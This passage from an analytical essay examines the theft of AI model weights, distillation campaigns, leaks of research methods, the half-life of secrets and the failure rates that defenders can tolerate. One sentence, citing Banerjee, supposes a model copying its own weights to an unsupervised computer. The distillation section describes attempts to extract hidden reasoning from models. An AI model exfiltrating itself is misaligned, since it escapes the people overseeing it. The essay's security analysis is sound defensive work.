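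That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta in a letter how it had weighed the risks of the release. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. Critics had warned that the leak would lead to a flood of spam and fraud. Criminals may well have used the leaked models, but nobody has publicly traced large-scale harm to them, and the models were weaker than chatbots already available to anyone online.

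In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, where people noticed that its answers resembled those of models made by Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old model, which he said carried a watermark. He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, and did not demand the model's removal. About four weeks later Mistral released a stronger model, which made the leaked one less valuable to customers and competitors.

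As far as anyone knows, Meta and Mistral each lost exclusivity because one member of a group they had trusted with the files passed them on, so no break-in was needed.

### Thefts in 2026 and the Khanna letters

Criminals now also steal models by breaking in. Google's threat researchers reported that, in the second quarter of 2026, extortionists stole proprietary models, source code and research from organisations in North America and Europe and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) lists technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and media among the industries affected. One healthcare organisation lost drug research and its own model, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026). Such a specialised model is probably worth most to the organisation that built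 it, so the criminals tried to sell it back instead of using it. In October, hackers also copied unfinished models from Fireworks AI that belonged to its customers.

No theft of weights from a frontier developer had become public by the end of November 2026. On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to illegally access their weights, and for details of how they protect the weights. Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, noted that few cases of stolen weights are known.

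The public record may well be incomplete. A developer may not notice that somebody has copied its weights, and breach disclosure laws mostly concern personal data. Khanna's question will not settle this, because a company can report only the attempts it noticed. But a criminal group that had stolen a leading model would have good reason to advertise it, as the groups in Google's report did. The lack of public reports is therefore better evidence against theft by extortionists than against theft by a state.

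### Reasons to steal a model, and reasons not to

An intelligence service or army could run a stolen model on secret documents or military plans without sending them to a foreign company that might read them or close the account. Banerjee adds that a thief could strip the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development, sell it to another government, or publish it on principle. He also says the thief could be the model itself, copying its own weights to a computer where nobody supervises it.

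A thief might also want to study the model's weaknesses. Someone with the weights can test the model in private as often as they like, then use what they learn to attack the developer's public service or an organisation that relies on it. The developer would notice only the attack itself, if anything.

Banerjee thinks the most valuable target is a model that its developer uses internally but has not released. He gives the hypothetical example of a model that makes AI research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal it and speed up its own research by as much, making it far easier to overtake the leader. The gain would depend on how many copies the thief could run, because both the model and the experiments it proposes need chips.

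For other purposes the thief may gain little. Banerjee argues that selling access to a stolen model would probably lose money, because a country such as Russia lacks the hardware to match OpenAI's prices. The weights also contain few of the developer's research methods. And if free models are only a few months behind, a thief has little reason to take the risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an OpenAI test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, in which the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model in August 2025. On that test, a thief who took the closed model would have gained almost nothing over someone who downloaded the open one.

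Abilities that a developer withholds because they are dangerous are a different case. The House committees cite Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release because of its hacking skills. Anyone who stole the model would have had those skills months before any open-weight model offered them.

Banerjee wrote his post in about an hour and calls it a quick overview, so it is better evidence of what the motives might be than of how strong they are. It does help to test Khanna's two main warnings, that theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead at a click. A small group would gain most from abilities that no open model has, and the danger would depend on what the stolen model could do. China would gain a strong model at once, but not the chips to serve it widely or the methods to build its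 successor, so a single theft would shrink the American lead sharply for a time without ending it.

### Distillation

Distillation, which OpenCode suspected in its own breach, lets a competitor copy much of a model's behaviour without obtaining its weights. The competitor trains its own "student" model on the answers of the "teacher" model. Companies often use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Google Cloud sells tools for this but forbids customers to distil its Gemini models without permission, which it regards as a form of intellectual property theft.

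American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling AI models on a huge scale. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

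The agencies said that these companies had been extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the agencies put the scale at billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) over millions of exchanges. The companies allegedly used intermediaries to get around the American developers' ban on users in China, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of engineers to save money. Some also tried to make the models reveal the reasoning behind their answers, which developers often hide because it is especially useful for training. A thief with the weights would see the full reasoning, because the model would run on the thief's own machines.

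Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. That is an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account, which helps to explain why a single account might not stand out. ITmedia reported that Google had described one campaign against its models that used more than 100 million prompts.

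China rejected the accusations the next day. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) includes a translation of the reply, in which the ministry called the charge baseless and without legal foundation. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private companies.

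The ministry is right that distillation is common, but this does not answer the allegation that the companies used false accounts and broke the terms they had accepted. The American developers it mentioned are not necessarily doing the same thing, because many Chinese models are free to download under licences that allow distillation. The American case also has gaps, because the developers' figures depend on their own judgement of who was behind each account, which outsiders cannot check.

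Outsiders cannot easily check the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work rather than a supplement. The House committees similarly concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to new methods, some of which it has published. Both explanations could be true, since a company can collect answers from a rival's model and train on them more efficiently than others do.

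Chinese companies that distil American models could still get ahead if they do more than copy, because a student model can learn from several teachers and from its developer's own research. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that these companies "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models.

A developer can respond to distillation in more ways than to a theft of weights, because it can see the questions, close the accounts and change the answers. The agencies advised companies to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, share what they find with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so the answers are less useful for training. Altered answers could also mislead honest customers wrongly suspected of distillation. Once the student model's developer publishes its weights, whatever the model learned cannot be recalled, as with any open-weight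 model.

### Leaked research methods

A developer's knowledge of how to build its models can also leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", which include model designs, ways of choosing training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it more cheaply. The RAND team judged these insights harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few well-guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and its staff's memories. Some of the most important are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Ronald Pelton sold the Soviet Union what he remembered of his work at the NSA, and an AI researcher could do the same without copying any files.

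Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, according to the RAND report. At that rate, a developer needs only about a third as much computing after a year to get the same result. A rival that obtained a year's worth of unpublished improvements, and could use them all, would benefit roughly as much as if it had tripled its hardware. However, much of the progress in those years came from published research, so the figure doesn't measure the value of any one company's secrets.

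The RAND team consulted 20 specialists in fields from AI research to hardware security and identified 44 ways methods could leak. The specialists thought recruiting insiders and exploiting careless staff or weak procedures would be highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. These are expert judgements, not a count of real incidents, but several recent cases fit them.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors said the engineer had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The case has not gone to trial.

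Outsiders have also broken into AI companies' systems. In 2023 a hacker reached OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. OpenAI said the hacker saw only channels open to the whole company. In July 2026 three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the repository that holds most of its code. In late October another security company, Cathedral Systems, said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached channels where staff discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic acknowledged only that Cathedral had accessed some business contacts and basic user records.

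OpenAI says that its main repository does not contain its weights or the critical details of its models, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with stricter controls. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the code could still see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

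Stolen methods can stay useful for longer than a stolen model, because a rival can apply them to every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make the model more helpful. A rival that had learned the technique before its developers published it would still have had to train its own models, but it could have used the technique to improve each one.

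Stolen methods are much harder to use than stolen weights, because the thief still has to train a model. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing power and data, as well as engineers who can turn a description into a working system. A criminal group without these would get little direct use from a stolen method, but could sell it to a company or government that has them.

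## How long does a stolen secret stay valuable?

A thief can keep a copied file forever, but the file may not stay useful that long. If every stolen secret went out of date as fast as a company's quarterly results, it would be wrong to call the loss "unrecoverable", because the owner would only have to wait. Personnel files and AI models lose their value at very different speeds.

### Peter Swire and the half-life of secrets

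A secret can lose its value because it gets out or because it goes out of date. *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (Swire, 2015) argues that many intelligence secrets that would once have lasted 25 years or more now come out much sooner. Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, had served on the group that reviewed American surveillance for President Obama after Edward Snowden's leaks. A US executive order still uses the longer period, requiring agencies to declassify documents after 25 years unless an exception applies.

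*The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, a preview of the paper in Just Security, attributes the shorter life of secrets to computing, the people who keep the secrets, and the way agencies now spy. Computing has made leaks easier to publish. Daniel Ellsberg struggled to get the Pentagon Papers into print, and in 2004 the New York Times held back a story about warrantless wiretaps for more than a year. Now anyone can post files online without an editor. Computing also helps outsiders work secrets out, as amateur astronomers do when they track spy satellites.

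Intelligence agencies also depend more on contractors, who move from job to job and sometimes list the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn. Swire met nobody in the agencies who called Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90 per cent of its employees would. The agencies need people with the same skills as those employees.

Spying now leaves more traces. A listening post outside the Soviet Union gave its targets no sign that it was there, but breaking into a computer can set off an alarm. Terrorism suspects use the same phones and software as everybody else, so tools that work on suspects also work on the public, and insiders have more reason to think the public should know about them. Messages also pass through many young companies with no history of keeping government secrets. Instagram, for example, had 30 million users and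 13 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012.

Swire concluded that officials should ask how a secret operation would look on the front page of a newspaper, since they will probably have to defend it sooner than their predecessors did. He wrote that the intelligence agencies had struggled to accept the government's first steps towards openness. No agency seems to have answered the paper in public. Outside government, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already cited the idea several times, as he noted in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (Schneier, 2015). John J. Martin, in a Huffington Post opinion piece, urged agencies to release as much as possible before the press revealed it.

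Swire's argument is plausible, but he did not measure a half-life. Outsiders cannot calculate one from a list of leaks, because they cannot count the secrets that agencies have kept. Some secrets still last for years, such as the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue, which the NSA kept to itself for more than five. Swire's main example, the theft of OPM's files, also fits his argument badly. The government is no longer the only one with the files, but as far as anyone knows the thieves have never published them, so they are still secret from almost everyone.

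If Swire is right, a theft often does the owner less harm than the classification rules suggest. When a secret would have come out in three years anyway, the owner loses only three years of secrecy, even if the rules would have kept it classified for 25.

### A formula for the value that remains

Other secrets go out of date while nobody reveals them. A simple model assumes that the value of keeping such a secret halves in every period of length *h*, its half-life. At age *t*, the value that remains is

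*V*(*t*) = *V*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *V*₀ is the value of secrecy when the information was new. If a thief copies the information at age *t*, *V*(*t*) is the most that the owner still had to lose.

Suppose an AI model has a half-life of four months and a thief copies it when it is eight months old. Its value has halved twice, so 25 per cent is left. Now suppose a personnel file has a half-life of 20 years, or 240 months, and a thief copies it at the same age. Nearly 98 per cent of its value is left, because 2^(−8/240) is about 0.977. Both thieves have permanent copies, but the model's owner has lost a quarter of what secrecy was originally worth, while the file's owner has lost almost all of it.

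| Age when stolen | Value left, AI model (half-life 4 months) | Value left, personnel file (half-life 20 years) |
|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 100% |
| 4 months | 50% | 99% |
| 8 months | 25% | 98% |
| 2 years | 2% | 93% |
| 10 years | Almost nothing | 71% |

Both half-lives are assumptions, and an error in the model's half-life changes the estimated loss much more. If the model's half-life were eight months, the theft at eight months would cost the owner 50 per cent of the original value instead of 25. If the file's half-life were ten years instead of 20, its remaining value would fall only from 98 per cent to 95.

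Few secrets lose value this smoothly. Quarterly results keep all their value until the announcement and then lose it at once. A personnel file can become more valuable as the person's career advances. Something can also be worth keeping secret after it is no longer useful, like the expired cipher settings that John Walker sold.

### The head start in trade-secret law

Judges face the same question when one company takes another's secret. The victim usually asks for an injunction, an order not to use the secret, and the court has to decide how long the order should last.

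Most American states have adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law. Its 1985 text protects information that has economic value because competitors do not know it, as long as the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. This protection ends once competitors generally know the information. A court may then keep an injunction in force for a reasonable period to remove the commercial advantage the thief gained by learning the secret early, which courts often call a "head start".

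The drafters gave an example of an industry with three companies. A has a valuable secret, B steals it, and a court forbids B to use it. C then lawfully works out the secret by buying A's product and taking it apart. The whole industry now knows the secret, so the order against B should end as soon as B has lost its head start. The drafters saw no reason for an injunction if honest competitors have caught up by the time the court decides the case.

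American appeals courts disagreed about this for decades. The strictest view comes from the Seventh Circuit's *Shellmar Products Co. v. Allen-Qualley Co.* (1936). Allen-Qualley had shown Shellmar, in confidence, how it made a wrapper for candy bars. Their talks about working together failed, Shellmar sold the wrapper anyway, and a court ordered it to stop. Patents granted to other inventors later described the whole process, so Shellmar asked the court to lift the order. The judges accepted that the process was no longer secret but refused, because lifting the order would let Shellmar "profit by its own wrong". In their view, Shellmar had acted in bad faith and so lost the right everyone else had to use what the patents disclosed.

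Judge Learned Hand took the opposite view in the Second Circuit's *Conmar Products Corp. v. Universal Slide Fastener Co.* (1949). Universal, a zip maker, had hired a Conmar employee who had promised not to reveal Conmar's methods. He designed a machine that Conmar said used seven of its secrets, which Conmar's own patents later disclosed. Hand held that Universal's liability for using the secrets ended when the patents came out. He saw no principle that justified punishing a wrongdoer by denying it information that was open to everyone else.

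The Ninth Circuit took a position between these in *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* (1965). Mincom, a division of the company now called 3M, had spent four years developing an unusually precise tape recorder. The head of the project left and helped found Winston, which hired many of his technicians and built an equally precise machine in about fourteen months. Sales of Mincom's machine were about to reveal the secret, and the trial court had forbidden Winston to use it for two years.

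Mincom wanted a permanent ban and Winston wanted none, but the appeals court upheld the two-year ban. It reasoned that a permanent ban would deprive the public of the engineers' skills, while no ban would let Winston keep its lead over competitors who had waited for the secret to come out. The ban should therefore last about as long as an honest competitor would need to build a similar machine after the disclosure. The judges thought Winston's fourteen months was a fair measure, but accepted a somewhat longer ban partly because outsiders would need time to work out how Mincom's machine was made.

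The same court applied this test to skis nine years later, in *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co Inc*. It approved a two-year ban on one stolen technique and a one-year ban on another. The Uniform Act's drafters followed these cases, although they noted that a Texas court had granted a perpetual injunction as a punishment as late as 1973.

Under the head-start rule, judges need only estimate how long an honest rival would have taken to work out the secret, not what the secret is worth each month. This is a better measure than the formula when judges can use a competitor's progress as a guide, as they could with Winston's. But an injunction binds only people within a court's reach, which excludes a foreign intelligence service. The rule also covers only commercial advantage, not other uses of the secret.

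It is uncertain how this applies to model weights. If a competitor independently built an equally good model, the developer would lose its lead, but its weights would still be secret. The developer could probably claim them as a trade secret for as long as their secrecy had some economic value, so its legal right might outlast its lead. In a fast-moving industry, the lead might also end before the court ruled.

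### How quickly open-weight models catch up

The best available measure of a closed model's lead is the time open-weight models take to match it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This comparison is lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of repeated estimates. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

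Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI published in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. That is above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. On a strict reading, Kimi K2.6 had therefore caught up with the frontier as it stood about five months earlier.

The gap averaged 8 points on the index, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. By that comparison, four months looks like a low estimate.

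Epoch gives two reasons why the estimated gap may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Developers of closed models also hold back some of their strongest models, and the index covers only models with enough public test results. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. It cautioned that people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting could make those models look worse than they are.

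The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open models were about seven months behind on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs. On a different index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI* (2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, though GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60.

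Buyers may not need the best model, so a closed model can lose customers to an open one that still trails it on the hardest tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, written for the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, that some of the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks behind most of Anthropic's rapid growth.

The four-month lag is not a four-month half-life. If a free model matched a closed one in every respect after four months, the closed model would have almost no exclusive value left, whereas the half-life formula would leave half. Some value usually survives because models with the same average score can differ greatly on particular tasks. The lag is also measured from release, so a thief who takes a model earlier has the time until release plus the lag.

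### The commercial lead and the danger of misuse

When a model is stolen, the developer's commercial lead and the danger of misuse can also last for different lengths of time. The lead ends when others catch up, which may take months. The danger that somebody will use the model to do harm ends only when defences against what it can do are in place.

The leak of the NSA's hacking tool EternalBlue ended the agency's advantage but made the tool more dangerous, because many more people could now use it against computers that lacked Microsoft's fix.

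A stolen AI model keeps its abilities when a better one appears. If it is good enough for a government to use to read its citizens' messages this year, it will be good enough next year. The thief can also train it further and connect it to newer tools, which may improve it. As hardware gets cheaper, more people could run a copy if the thief passed it on.

Some defences against a stolen model take much longer than others. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, defenders can use a similar model to find and fix the same flaws, perhaps within weeks for a web service that one company controls. Old hospital computers and industrial equipment may wait years for a fix, or never get one. Help with making a biological weapon would stay useful for longer still, because nobody can patch the human body, and vaccines, detection and controls on dangerous materials take years to put in place. Someone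 whose government reads their messages may have no defence at all. Nobody has measured how long such dangers last in the way Epoch has measured the commercial lag.

A good objection to treating the clocks separately is that the theft adds little to the danger once open-weight models match the stolen one, because anyone who wants to do harm can then download an equivalent. Suppose a thief takes a model on the day of its release, open models catch up in month 4, and defences are ready in month 30. The danger lasts for 30 months, but the theft is responsible mainly for the first four.

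This argument limits how much blame the theft deserves, and it may well hold for ordinary fraud or spam. But it depends on open models acquiring the specific dangerous skill. Epoch's index measures general ability, and a developer of open models might filter out knowledge of biological threats or decide not to publish a model that is too good at hacking. A law could also forbid publication. The thief's copy would then remain one of the few dangerous ones until the defences were ready.

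Even a four-month head start can do serious damage if defenders needed those months to prepare. Someone who stole a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could use that time to look for software flaws that nobody had fixed yet. The stolen model might be out of date by the end of the year, but a hospital whose data was taken in the meantime could not undo the theft.

The harm from a theft can therefore outlast the secret's value, and a secret can also lose its value while stolen copies remain. China can no longer exploit the CIA's old communications system, but the deaths of the sources it killed are permanent. The leaked copies of Meta's first LLaMA model are probably still on many people's disks, but hardly anyone has a reason to run them because much better models have been free to download for years.

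## How much failure can defenders tolerate against theft?

Nobody stops every intrusion, so security planners assume that some will succeed. If an intrusion only interrupts a service, the owner can tolerate several a year as long as repairs are quick. If an intrusion copies a secret that nobody can change, the first success can permanently end the owner's exclusive control of it, however quickly engineers clean up. Such a secret therefore requires a much lower failure rate than a service does, and how much lower depends mainly on how long the secret must be kept.

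### The case for tolerating failures

Engineers define resilience as a system's ability to keep working through an attack and recover afterwards. *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (2018) describes two hypothetical systems that work equally well until an attack damages them equally. The more resilient one regains more of its performance in a given time. According to *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), designers should accept that some attacks will succeed and decide beforehand which parts the system can lose while the rest keeps running.

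Official advice is similar. In December 2026 Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), urged organisations to be able to isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, analysed an operator who repeatedly decides whether to respond to attacks. Even an operator who detects every attack can do better in the long run by sometimes not responding, because constant countermeasures may cost more than occasional security failures. This result depends on the system being able to return to a secure state after each failure.

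*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects the main arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and lists resilience among nine points in defenders' favor. Defenders can limit the damage an attack does by keeping backups, paper ballots and manual controls, and by leaving the most dangerous systems off the internet. Lohn thinks AI could help by spotting risks that people miss, but could also make recovery harder if people lose the skills or controls they need to work without it, as with a self-driving car that has no steering wheel.

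Lohn's list of attackers' advantages includes the argument that an attacker needs only one success to achieve many goals. He added two qualifications that matter for theft. Defenders may need to hold out only until the information no longer matters, and an attacker who wants to stay inside a network may have to break in again each time the defenders expel them.

Lohn also examined the claim that cyberattacks usually have small, reversible effects. He thought this might understate the value of spying, and warned against relying on a record from years when the strongest states were mostly at peace. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) comes closer to separating theft from disruption. In its example, a cloud service exposes confidential information. The service may recover technically, but the exposure can still severely harm its users and operators.

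Some writers on AI safety hope that AI systems that reliably do what their operators intend could protect society from hostile ones. They often compare this kind of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, because each layer has holes but the next layer covers most of them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* favours this approach but also describes a limit to it, the "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one area, such as hacking or biological weapons, and that victory is enough to take over, then the defenders' successes elsewhere do not save them. This conclusion follows directly from the assumption that one victory can be enough. The assumption also holds, on a smaller scale, for an irreplaceable secret, which a single theft is enough to lose.

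Strong defenses in one area can still make up for weak ones in another. If hospitals and power companies had already fixed the flaws that a stolen AI model could find, the thief would have less to attack.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

A well-known argument that AI will eventually favour defenders does not rely on repair at all. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled a contest in which both sides look for unknown flaws in the same software. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If the software has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, both at random, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

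*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. It then falls as both find more, and reaches zero when the defender finds all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that AI could have this effect by making flaws easier to find.

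To prevent theft, a defender has to find nearly every flaw. If each side finds nine of a system's ten flaws, the defender has missed only one, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the attacker has found it. A company worried about outages has far less to fear from one usable flaw than from several, whereas one may be enough for a thief to steal a file.

Some of the model's simplifications favour the attacker and others favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that nobody introduces new flaws during the contest, although programmers do so all the time. They also pointed out that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. The model covers a single round, so it leaves out repairs after an attack.

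### Fifty attempts a year

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference repair makes. Suppose attackers make 50 independent attempts a year to break into an organisation, each with a 2 per cent chance of success. On average, one succeeds each year.

First suppose that each success puts the organisation's system out of action until engineers restore it. If *n* is the number of attempts a year, *p* the chance that each succeeds and *R* the recovery time in days, the share of time lost is about

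*n* × *p* × *R* / 365

With a recovery time of ten days, this gives 10/365, or 2.7 per cent. The formula works as long as outages are short compared with the time between them.

Now suppose that each success copies the organisation's one valuable secret. It stays secret only if every attempt fails, so the chance that it survives for *T* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*nT*) ≈ e^(−*npT*)

where e is about 2.718. The chance is about 37 per cent after one year. After ten years it is e^(−10), about 0.005 per cent, or one in 22,000. The organisation that suffers an outage every year has a working system more than 97 per cent of the time, while the one with the secret has almost certainly lost it.

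| Chance of success per attempt | Recovery time | Share of time out of action | Chance the secret survives ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 days | 2.7% | 0.005% |
| 2% | 1 day | 0.27% | 0.005% |
| 0.2% | 10 days | 0.27% | 37% |
| 0.02% | 10 days | 0.03% | 90% |

An organisation that restores its system ten times faster loses a tenth as much time, the same reduction it would get from cutting the number of successful attacks to a tenth. Faster recovery does not help keep the secret, because the second formula does not include recovery time. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret for ten years, the organisation must cut the chance of success per attempt to about 0.02 per cent, or roughly one in 4,700.

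The requirement is much easier to meet if the secret has to last only four months, the average time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Attackers would make about 17 attempts in that time. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of them, defenders would have to keep each attempt's chance of success to about 0.6 per cent, or one in 160. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, the secret would have a 72 per cent chance of lasting the four months.

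The owner of a fast-ageing secret can therefore tolerate about thirty times the failure rate that the owner of a ten-year secret can. But a developer also has to protect a model before its release, which adds to the four months. If that brought the total to a year, the developer could tolerate only about a 0.2 per cent chance of success per attempt.

### A standard for model weights

In an online discussion of AI security, one commenter wanted an "80-90%" chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal a model's weights would fail over two years. The commenter thought this standard roughly matched SL5, the highest of five security levels that RAND has defined for weights. RAND compares the attackers at that level to 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of the public's and who spend years on one operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and the resources of a state.

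An 80 per cent chance of avoiding theft for two years is about 89 per cent a year, because 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. A 90 per cent chance over two years is about 95 per cent a year. The standard therefore allows a chance of theft of about 5 to 11 per cent a year. If attackers made 50 independent attempts a year, each could have at most about a 0.1 to 0.2 per cent chance of success for defenders to stay within that range.

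Whether this is strict enough depends on how long the weights must stay secret. At the same rate, they would have a 96 to 98 per cent chance of staying secret for four months, which should satisfy a developer that wants only to protect its commercial lead. Over ten years the chance would fall to between 33 and 59 per cent, which would be poor protection for a model whose dangerous abilities stay useful that long.

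The calculation also covers only one developer. The commenter used "top-priority" to mean one of the state's three most important cyber operations of the year. The state could aim all three at different companies with equally good models. If each company met the standard and the outcomes were independent, the chance that none of them lost a model in two years would be between 51 and 73 per cent.

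Another participant, who had worked in formal security, thought the standard was unattainable. This person believed that nothing short of not creating the model could give it an 80 per cent chance of withstanding such an effort for two years, and that companies would never accept the isolation RAND recommends. There is no public record of comparable attempts to steal weights, so neither participant could draw on one. The figures help show what a standard would imply, but they do not measure how safe any company's weights are.

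### Attempts that are not independent

The formula assumes that the outcomes of different attempts are independent, which is often wrong. Criminals send the same malware to thousands of targets, and a network that stops it once will usually stop it again. If all 50 attempts in a year used one technique, they would succeed or fail together. Suppose attackers tried one new technique each year, with a 2 per cent chance of success. The secret would then have an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years, compared with less than 0.01 per cent if all 500 attempts were independent. The number of different techniques can therefore matter much more than the number of attempts.

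AI could make attempts more varied. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) studied attackers who could launch huge numbers of independent attempts, and reached a fairly hopeful conclusion. He assumed that an attacker must get through several layers of defence, such as a password check, a firewall and a system that looks for unusual behaviour. If each layer fails with probability *q*, the chance that an attempt gets through *k* independent layers is *q*^*k*, which shrinks quickly as the defender adds layers.

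In one of Lohn's examples, each layer of defence is weak, failing 43 per cent of the time. Ten such layers would keep the chance of any breach in five attempts to about 0.1 per cent. By the same formula, about 25 layers would keep the chance that low over a million attempts.

The calculation makes keeping a secret for ten years look less hopeless. Five of these weak layers would let through about 1.5 per cent of attempts, close to the 2 per cent in the example of 50 attempts a year. Ten layers would let through about 0.02 per cent, the rate needed for a 90 per cent chance of keeping a secret for ten years. An organisation might need only twice as many layers to achieve the required reduction of about a hundredfold in its failure rate.

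Real layers tend to fail together, which weakens this reasoning. A stolen administrator's password may get an intruder past several layers at once, and a flaw in an exposed web service may lead straight to the data. Lohn himself gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read private information from web servers with few other defences in the way. Extra layers also cost money and slow people down.

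Attackers can also learn from their failures. Lohn considered the extreme case in which a layer stays broken once an attacker has beaten it. The attacker can then beat the layers one at a time, and needs on average only *k*(1 − *q*)/*q* failed attempts to get past *k* layers that each fail with probability *q*. Two layers that each fail 2 per cent of the time would stop all but one in 2,500 independent attempts, but a learning attacker would get past both after about 98 failures.

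Defenders can reduce the risk by detecting attempts. Lohn assumed that when they discover an attacker, they identify and repair every layer that attacker has broken. In his example, an organisation has 15 layers, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, and it detects 5 per cent of attempts. If 100,000 separate attackers try, the chance that at least one gets through every layer undetected is just under 5 per cent. Doubling any one of the detection rate, the number of layers or the effort needed to break each layer would reduce this to around one in 100 million.

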